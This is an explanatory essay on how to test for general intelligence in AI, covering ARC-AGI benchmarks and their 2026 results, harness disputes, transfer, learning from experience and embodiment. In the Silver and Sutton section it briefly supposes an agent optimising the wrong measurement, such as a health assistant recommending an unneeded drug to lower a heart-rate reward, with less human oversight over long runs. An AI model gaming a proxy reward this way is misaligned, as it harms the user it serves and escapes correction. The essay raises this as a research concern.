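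Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's, and the tester's choice of values affects the result. In practice, Chollet advises comparing only systems with similar priors to see which needs less practice to reach the same level of skill. He adds that a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it.

Taken literally, that advice rules out every large language model. The formula is less strict because it counts only knowledge relevant to the task. Training on Proust's novels gives a model almost no unfair advantage in a puzzle about coloured squares, so the fairness of the comparison depends on how much text about coloured squares the model was trained on.

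### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Along with his theory, Chollet published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles, of which he kept 200 private. Each puzzle gives about three worked examples of its rule, and the solver must construct the answer grid from scratch, including its size. Every cell has to be right, and the original rules allowed three tries.

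The puzzles are meant to require only "core knowledge", which people have from birth, according to one theory in developmental psychology. It includes basic geometry and the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small quantities can be added or compared. Language models typically receive each grid as an array of numbers. In this made-up example, 1 is a blue square, 2 is a red square and 0 is an empty square.

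| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 2 1 |
| Example 2 | 1 0 0 2 0 0 | 1 2 0 0 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 0 2 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 2 1 0 0 |
| Test | 0 1 0 0 2 2 | ? |

The red object slides towards the blue one until they touch, so the answer is 0 1 2 2 0 0. A program that erases all the red and puts one red square beside the blue one would fit all three examples but fail the test. The solver has to treat the two red squares as a single object, although no example contained an object of that size. Real puzzles are usually much bigger, with a median grid of about nine by ten.

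Chollet reported in 2019 that no existing machine-learning method seemed able to make progress on his ARC benchmark. He thought people could program a human-level solver to do a wide range of tasks by showing it a few demonstrations of each. He called this "highly speculative" and noted that researchers once had similar hopes for chess.

The percentage scores below come from *ARC-AGI-3*, TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The scores are not all for the same set of puzzles.

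| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20 | – |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5 | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | – | 24 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | – | 54 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | – | 91.25 |

The 2020 winner tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. The best entry of 2024 used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the new puzzle's examples before the network answers.

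ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but often combined several rules in one puzzle, and people needed about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the earlier version. Early that year, no system on the public leaderboards scored above 5 per cent, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. Less than two years later, the best models scored above 95 per cent.

Much of the progress came from letting models reason at test time. Language models that answer immediately did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, reports that they were still doing badly in March 2026. The first big improvement came from OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

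ARC puzzles suit this method because a solver can check its guesses against the example outputs, which a correct rule must reproduce. Software from the company Poetiq, described in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, has a language model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, corrects errors and combines the results of several independent attempts. Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a similar system in which several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces and another agent revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, running offline on four graphics processors for twelve hours.

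This is fairly close to the solver that Chollet sketched in 2019, which would generate candidate programs and submit the three most promising. He expected people would first have to write a special programming language with core knowledge built in, but that turned out to be unnecessary, since language models evidently learn a usable notion of an object in training.

The leaderboards also report efficiency, mostly in dollars. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at $77.16 per puzzle, and Poetiq scored 54 per cent at $30.57. NVARC scored 24 per cent at 20 cents, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet's formula measures efficiency by information instead, so a cheap system that had practised on a million similar puzzles would score badly.

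Such practice probably happened. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's working included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". These match ARC's colour code, but the prompt did not mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. The model must have learned the code in training. The public puzzles use the same code as the private ones, so this does not show that the model had seen any private puzzles.

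*ARC-AGI-3* describes a subtler problem: a developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. NVARC's winning method also included artificial training data. Each private puzzle may still be new to the system, but its developers know the type well and can produce as much practice material as they want, so a test of broad generalisation becomes closer to a test of local generalisation. Chollet had warned against tasks with an unlimited supply of practice data, and had believed that ARC's puzzles were hard to generate artificially.

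Systems never trained on internet text are the closest available substitute for the missing untrained copy. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch only on ARC puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde points out that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need, so nearly half of ARC-AGI-1 seems to require only near transfer. Faisal mentions another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, that scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

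In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that searches for short rules that explain the examples, using some built-in core knowledge and no neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of computing time each.

The gap between these results and GPT-6.2's 95.8 per cent is too big to dismiss, but it doesn't measure transfer from general reading, because the large model also has far more weights, reasons for longer and was probably trained on similar puzzles. By Chollet's measure, one of the small systems might score higher, because it starts with so little. Vakde considers ARC still unsolved as a test of learning from little data.

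High scores on the puzzles have not always carried over to other tasks. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but under 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions and assume the same core knowledge. That autumn Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7 and 83.9 per cent on the puzzles, but 2.55 and 72.44 per cent on the games.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

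Changing the rules of a familiar task helps to expose leaked answers and can also test transfer. Most people and models know that 27 + 36 = 63. In base nine, where the digits stop at 8, the same sum is 64. An answer of 63 suggests the model relied on habit, while 64 suggests it applied the new rule. The tester should also ask the model to count to twenty in base nine, to check that it understood the instruction.

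On the altered programming tasks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each kept slightly more than four-fifths of its original score. Models that could only recite old solutions should have failed nearly every task where the change made those solutions wrong. Most of the skill therefore seems to transfer to slightly changed tasks, which is near transfer. The results provide little evidence about far transfer, since adding a rule about lower-case filenames leaves most of a programming task unchanged.

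People also do worse when familiar tasks change. Chollet cites studies in which people quickly found almost the shortest route through a small set of points. When the researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Their skill with short routes is a real ability rather than memorisation, but it works best on the kind of problem it developed for. The same may be true of a model whose score drops when a task changes.

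Chollet proposes a more demanding version of the test for games. Developers train a system on one game, and an independent referee then presents several related games, not just new levels of the old one, that the developers have never seen. The score depends on how much practice the system needs to reach a set standard in each new game, with an adjustment for difficulty. For example, a system trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends. A weaker version would give it new Dota 2 characters, which a strong human player can often use well on the first try.

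This design also makes the lack of an untrained copy of the model less of a problem. Suppose experienced chess players need ten games to play well under a new rule, and a language model that is equally good at ordinary chess needs forty. The tester still can't tell how much the model's earlier learning reduced the practice it needed, but can conclude that the model adapted less efficiently than people with the same skill.

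### The argument that chatbots already showed transfer

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig think that language models passed this kind of test years ago. According to Musser, they based their 2023 case for AGI on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The models were trained to predict the next word, but they could also translate, summarise and write simple programs. On this view, training on a single task had transferred to an open-ended range of others.

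Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. This isn't true of people, because brain damage can destroy someone's ability to speak or understand words but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. They can also use other software for tasks they do poorly.

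The argument depends on what "directly trained" means. Predicting words was the only goal of the early training, but the text included millions of translations, summaries and programs. A model that learns to predict the next word of an English sentence printed beside its French original is being trained to translate. Much of what impressed people in 2023 may therefore have been local generalisation across a huge number of familiar tasks. No earlier program had that kind of breadth. But the models of that time did badly on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles were much harder to find in the training data. If AGI requires broad generalisation, that is a good reason to think the announcement was premature.

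Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that larger models and more data produce only "broader narrow intelligence". He accepts that large models cover a remarkable range of tasks, but objects that people still have to choose the prompts and settings, and that a network cannot change its structure to suit a problem, even when a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) would work better. Requiring a network to change its structure seems too strict. A postal worker's brain does not have to become a decision tree for her to sort parcels, and a language model can write a decision tree as a program and run it.

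By late 2026, the evidence for transfer went beyond chatbots that could translate. Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Neither Claude nor its developers could have had the proof in advance, so the task was new to both. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude, since Alpöge brought his own expertise.

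Mathematics is also a subject in which models are heavily trained and computers can check answers. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models succeed only where they have both plenty of knowledge and exact feedback, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the subject. The contrast is overstated, because people also reason much better about familiar things, and hardly anyone proves a theorem in a field they have never studied. But it does suggest testing for far transfer in subjects with little written material and no automatic way to mark answers.

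## Testing learning in an unfamiliar environment

A newly invented game meets half of that description because nobody has written about it, but a computer can still tell when the player has won. It also tests learning from new experience, because the player has to find out the rules by playing.

### Atari games

Programs learned games by playing them long before anyone claimed that AGI had arrived. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver and colleagues, 2015) described a DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari 2600 games. The program received only the screen's pixels and the score, and had to discover which joystick moves led to points. In 29 of the games it did at least three-quarters as well as a professional games tester.

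The program's neural network estimated how many points each possible move would eventually bring. Training repeatedly adjusted these estimates towards a target:

target = points won by the move + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen)

Here γ is 0.99, so later points count slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose the player fires a shot that earns no points yet, and the best move on the next screen has an estimate of 10. The target for firing is then 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. If the network's estimate was 7, training raises it a little. After millions of such corrections, even moves made long before a hit have sensible estimates.

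The program needed far more practice than a person. It played about 38 days' worth of each game, while the human tester practised for about two hours. The program scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past several dangers before earning any points, because random moves almost never earned a point it could learn from.

DeepMind also trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, although all had the same design, so the network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) moved the paddle in Breakout slightly, and a similar program that had mastered the original game did far worse. DeepMind's Agent57 later beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, but it too trained on each game separately.

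These programs did not settle whether a machine can learn from experience that nobody prepared it for, because their designers chose the game, supplied the score and kept training them until the results were good. A person can often work out an unknown game within minutes without such preparation.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026 to test machines in the same position. According to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, should win and must reply with an action. The model also learns which controls work.

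The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and most games use only some of these. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In a game called ls20, the player has to steer around a map, transform a symbol until it matches an object, and bring it to that object. A new player has to work out all of this, including that the goal is to match the symbol.

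The games assume the same core knowledge as the older ARC puzzles, along with some everyday physics, such as falling and bouncing. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

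An early version of the test was too easy to beat by luck. In a 2025 competition described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winning program mainly learned which clicks changed something on the screen and then tried many of them. It took 255,964 actions to finish 18 levels. The designers then decided that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they made allowances for the tutorials.

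They also tried to make each game new. They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. This standard is loose, because if each solution took 1,000 lines and a joint program took 1,100, the games would pass even though they would share most of their logic.

Most of the games are private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. In April the designers described the private games as significantly harder. But in its current testing policy, ARC Prize expects systems to score higher on the semi-private set, which it uses for commercial models, than on the public games. The private games may still use different ideas, but the increase in difficulty from public to private is evidently smaller than the paper suggested.

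### How people did

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person could attempt a game only once, and staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The launch announcement gave humans a score of 100 per cent, which means only that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42 per cent. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games under the official formula.

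### The scoring formula

The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it uses. For each completed level,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the system's number of actions and h is the human baseline, the median among the people who completed that level. (The formula printed in the paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 1.32, but the text gives 1.15.) Thinking is free, since only moves that go to the game count as actions.

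Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on:

game score = Σ (weight × level score) / Σ weights

The total is the average over all games. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a system takes 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first three levels and fails the last two.

| Level | Weight | Actions | Level score | Weight × level score |
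|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | Failed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | Failed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 1.6875 |

The game score is 1.6875 / 15, or 11.25 per cent, although the system completed three of the five levels. If it had matched the baseline on all three, it would have scored 40 per cent. It could not have scored higher without finishing level 4, because the rules limit a game score to the weighted share of levels completed.

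To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline on a level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4 per cent.

A system that beats the baseline on one level can offset a slower result on another. If it scores 1.15 on the first four levels and 0.8 on the fifth, the weighted average is 103 per cent, which is capped at 100 under the rules. ARC Prize has written that a score of 100 per cent means matching or beating the baseline on every level, but that is untrue under its own scoring rules.

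At launch, The Decoder reported, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median, which is less strict, partly because one unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 1 to 1.15. Suppose six people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The old baseline was 24 and the new one is 40, so the score for a system that takes 40 actions rises from 36 to 100 per cent. ARC Prize put the overall effect of its changes at half a percentage point, but the best models then scored below 1 per cent, so the changes could add little to their scores.

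momom2, a critic on an internet forum, called the contrast between 100 per cent for people and less than 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen the measure to get the result. The complaint is fair about the headline. People score 100 by definition, however many of them give up, and squaring makes a mediocre player look hopeless. But no reasonable formula would have rescued the models of March 2026, which could hardly complete a level.

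### Results from March to December 2026

The table gives percentage scores on the semi-private games, taken from the ARC-AGI-3 paper, OpenAI, The Decoder, ARC Prize and Faisal. The standard harness keeps only what the model writes in its replies. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
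| March | Grok-4.20 | 0.1 | – |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the next models after March, also scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra was then the first model to reach 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

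ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* details the September result. With the provider adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Models that worked out a game's rules generally played it about as efficiently as people, while the rest made no progress. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they won.

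Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, which rules it had found and what to do next. In a game with movable parts, which it identified by colour number, one plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so that experiment provides little basis for comparing Astra with people.

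The comparison of action counts has a weakness too. People earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing for using few moves, so they had reason to hurry, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than thinking about it. A few replayed levels to improve their efficiency, but most probably didn't care about it. Astra had no limit on how long it could think before each move, so part of its lead may come from thinking longer rather than learning faster. Players paid to use fewer moves would be a better comparison.

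People still cost much less than Astra, whose best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### The gap between harnesses

The biggest dispute over Astra's result is about the 37-point gap between its two scores. Constantin (2026) argued the position stated in the headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize itself had given grounds for suspicion by refusing, in its April paper, to use any harness for official scores.

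Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search the record of its earlier moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of a game called tr87 but stayed at 0 on another game, bp35. From this result, the paper's main evidence, ARC Prize concluded that such software does not carry over to new games.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The Duke researchers had built their harness around three other games and had not seen tr87 or bp35, so the success on tr87 was a case of transfer. And bp35 was hard for people too, as only 2 of its 14 human players finished it. The harness seems to have given the model a better memory, which was enough for tr87 but not for bp35.

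OpenAI investigated the memory problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly, and found two causes. The official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only the moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen is 4,096 characters, so at most 42 screens would fit, and some levels take people 50 moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much output.

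Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports and labels scores from both setups. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness.

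The adapter's score seems the fairer of the two for a comparison with people, because human players do not lose their train of thought after every key press. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games with similar settings, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the model. The standard harness tests a different but useful skill, deciding what to write down for later, so a low score there does not show that a model cannot learn.

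Open-source entries to ARC Prize's 2026 competition also suggest that general memory matters more than tricks for particular games. Frieder's system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, running offline on one graphics card. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code, and did not train its weights on the test games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent. When the team won an earlier prize in July, it told ARC Prize that its model had done worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised.

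Small differences between the top scores mean little because ARC Prize runs each test once. Astra's 99.9 per cent was the best of six runs at different reasoning settings, though the other five scored at least 96.7. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with its reasoning switched off but only 17.5 per cent with a little reasoning switched on.

### What the games leave out

Astra's result is strong evidence that a machine can learn the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. In March no frontier model could do this. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, and points out that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals".

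The games are deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same position always has the same result, so a player can learn a rule from a single trial. A tenant whose shower runs cold when the neighbours do their washing has a harder problem, because the water is sometimes cold for other reasons and sometimes stays warm while the washing machine is on. She has to collect cases and tolerate exceptions. The games are also closed-ended, meaning that each has a definite way to win and then stops. Nobody tells the tenant that the shower is the thing to think about, or when she has solved the problem.

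The games are also easier than ordinary life because nothing changes while the player thinks. A new waiter has to learn the restaurant's routines while customers are calling, and can't undo a dropped tray. The games don't test what a player still remembers a week later.

Another doubt is how new the games were to Astra. It had presumably not met the rules of each private game, but OpenAI knew the type of test well and had been studying it since at least July. As with the earlier ARC puzzles, a company could train a model on huge numbers of imitations without seeing a private game. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, but nobody could tell from a score alone. To find out, researchers could test Astra in an equally strange environment in another format, such as one that uses sounds or spreadsheets.

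In April, ARC Prize wrote that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", and offered the human results as proof that AGI had not arrived. Five months later a model beat the human baseline, and ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI. The two judgements are consistent if learning such games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. The foundation defines AGI as covering every skill a person can acquire, and 55 games of one kind are a small sample of those skills. It also says it warned at launch against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

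The next version, ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans for early 2027, may be harder to justify on those terms. It will test whether systems can invent new ideas, which most people rarely do, so the choice of human comparison group will matter even more.

### How much data a learner needs

A machine that learns a new game in fewer moves than a person may still have needed far more training beforehand. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition for models trained on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of about 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as much. Critics argue that if intelligence is the ability to learn, a system that needs so much more material than a child must have very little intelligence.

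Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who hold that AI already has human-level intelligence, reply that a chess master who took many years to learn the game is no less a master than one who learned it quickly. They argue that a machine, like a person, should be judged by the ability it ends up with.

This reply is good when the task is fixed in advance, as with the robot surgeon, but weaker when the machine must learn something new. For example, if a chess club needs someone to learn an unfamiliar game by Saturday, slow progress at chess counts against a player.

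The comparison with a child is less lopsided than it looks from word counts alone, because children learn from much more than words. LeCun has estimated that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. Over 16,000 waking hours, roughly the first four years of life, that comes to about 115 trillion bytes, which is more than the text used to train Llama 3. But blind children also learn to talk, so vision can't fully explain how children learn language from so few words.

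Defenders of AI also argue that a baby does not start from nothing, since hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped its brain. On this view, a model's training corresponds to evolution and childhood together. This is partly right, but a baby can inherit only what fits in the genome. At two bits for each of its three billion letters, the genome holds about 750 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a model's training text. A baby may therefore inherit good methods of learning, but not encyclopaedic knowledge.

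It is more useful to distinguish the data a model needs before anyone uses it from the experience it needs afterwards. Training still takes far more data than a person needs to learn, but a model in use can learn from quite little. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Astra's games also suggest that models can learn from little experience in use, with the caveat that the human players were hurrying.

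This answers the objection for tasks like these, where everything the system has to learn fits into its input or notes, but not for skills that seem to need changes to the weights. If a model needs a million examples to learn a new skill that a trainee learns from twenty, the trainee is the better learner, however many other skills the model has.

### Learning from experience instead of human data

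Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also think the era of training on human data is over, but for a different reason. David Silver worked on the Atari program, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality human text, or soon will, and that a system that imitates people cannot discover what people do not know. A model trained on texts from three centuries ago would explain the world with Newton's mechanics and could not arrive at quantum theory by rereading them. It would have to make predictions, test them by experiment and notice when they were wrong.

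Experience, by contrast, does not run out, and it gets more informative as the learner improves. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through trial and error, with software checking each one.

They want future agents, unlike chatbots, to operate in one long stream of experience lasting months or years, rather than in short separate conversations. An agent should act on the world directly and judge its success by what happens there, rather than by whether a person liked the answer. It should also plan in terms of the consequences of its actions, and need not reason in human language. For example, a health assistant might follow a user's sleep and heart rate for a year, try out different advice and learn what works for that user.

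The danger is that the agent pursues the wrong measurement. An assistant rewarded for a low resting heart rate might recommend a drug that the user doesn't need. Silver and Sutton suggest combining many measurements and letting the user's feedback adjust how much each one counts. This brings back human judgement, but of results people have experienced instead of advice they have only read. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent acting alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in.

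The 2026 results support part of their case. The models that learned ARC-AGI-3's games had trained on tasks that reward success, while older models that mostly imitated human text did badly on ARC puzzles. But the newer models had trained on human text too. Astra started each new game with concepts such as mazes, guards and levers, presumably learned from that text, and this may be why it needed so few moves. The Atari program started without such concepts and needed 38 days. So far, human data and experience seem to complement each other.

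Learning from a long stream of experience remains largely untested. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person a few minutes, and even the agents that carried notes from task to task did so over only tens of problems. Testing an assistant that is supposed to learn over a year would take a year, and at the present rate its developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

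## Whether general intelligence requires a body

A system without a body can take nearly every test described so far. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of its games with a few keys and a grid of coloured cells, and never had to lift anything. Whether this limits its claim to general intelligence depends on what people mean by embodiment. The Philosopher's *artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction* warns that the word covers a deceptive variety of positions, whose defenders have common enemies (above all Descartes) more than common aims. In arguments about AGI, people often run together four claims:

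- The constitutive claim: a body is part of what intelligence is, so nothing without one could be intelligent.
- The developmental claim: a system can become intelligent only by growing up, or training, with a body.
- The meaning claim: words mean nothing to a system that has had no bodily contact with the things they name.
- The task claim: a general system must be able to do physical tasks, because people can.

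A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone who holds only the developmental claim can agree that a gymnast who becomes completely paralysed at forty is as intelligent as before. If they hold only the task claim, they can agree that a chatbot understands the word "coffee" but still refuse to call it AGI until it can make coffee.

### A body as part of intelligence

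The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus stated the classic version of the constitutive claim in AI. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people deal with the world mainly by skill, which nobody can write down as a list of facts and rules. One of his examples was a chair, which is for sitting on. Sitting depends on which way knees bend, on getting tired and on customs such as eating at tables. A person doesn't need these facts listed because she has a body that sits, but a programmer trying to define "chair" would have to list them, then add more facts about when the first ones apply, and so on without end.

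Dreyfus's criticism fit the programs of his time, which ran on written facts and rules. It fits language models less well, because nobody enters their knowledge by hand. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, suggests that training on so much text may give these models much of the background Dreyfus had in mind. He adds that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt a text model to control a body, with brief further training. In these systems, knowing about an action seems to be close to knowing how to do it.

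The roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised the same programs on different grounds. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, and *Intelligence without representation* (1991) describes robots with no central model of their surroundings. Each had layers of simple behaviour that ran at the same time. In one robot, the lowest layer made it move away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Another robot, Herbert, roamed the offices of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting empty drinks cans. Its hand closed when a can broke a light beam between the fingers, so it did not need to record where the can was.

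Herbert is evidence that a machine can behave sensibly without an internal model if it has a body that lets it keep checking the world. But a machine with a rich internal model and no body might also be intelligent. Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that move and perceive well, then very little time by comparison to add reasoning and writing. He inferred that reasoning is easy to add once an animal can move and perceive well. AI has acquired these abilities in roughly the opposite order.

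Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They note that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that human abilities are continuous with those of other animals, such as chimpanzees and dolphins. They accept that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but think a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. The argument from examples is weak because these agents also have other things in common, such as needing oxygen, and the examples alone can't show which shared features intelligence requires.

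Chalmers argues against a closely related thesis, that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense (he counts awareness of one's own body as a sense). He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses or even mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The idea is an old one. In the eleventh century Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown, floating in still air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still be certain that he existed. (Chalmers notes that this man has senses and merely isn't using them.)

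Chalmers argues that a pure thinker is conceivable, and that what is conceivable is possible unless there is some reason to think otherwise. He then considers possible reasons. One is that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is that all thinking involves processes in the body. In each case he finds decent evidence that some thinking depends on the senses, the body or the surroundings, but little evidence that all of it does.

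Chalmers's argument seems strong enough to refute the view that nothing without a body could think at all. It gives weaker support to the claim that general intelligence needs no body, because a pure thinker, which has no senses, would have a narrow range. Chalmers himself says it could not fully grasp redness or dancing, and arguably not space. It could speculate that something outside it was causing its thoughts, but would have little way to find out what.

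In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues argue that the demand for a body reflects an "anthropocentric bias" that people apply only to AI. People would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and communicated by radio, and they would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, which did not diminish his intelligence.

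Will Conner, a commenter there, replied that Hawking was always an embodied human being. Hawking also had ordinary use of his limbs until he was about twenty, so his case counts only against the view that a being must currently be able to move well to be intelligent. Similarly, a brain in a vat that once had a body would be like Hawking, and nobody knows whether a brain grown in a vat would think.

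The radio alien is the best of the three, because listeners would call it intelligent before they knew whether it had a body. That is good evidence that a body is not part of what people mean by "intelligent". Conner objects that being intelligent may not be the same as being generally intelligent. He also rejects the charge of bias, since people who insist on a body often accept that molluscs are intelligent. As he understands them, they think general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, and they do not think flesh is special.

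### Growing up with a body

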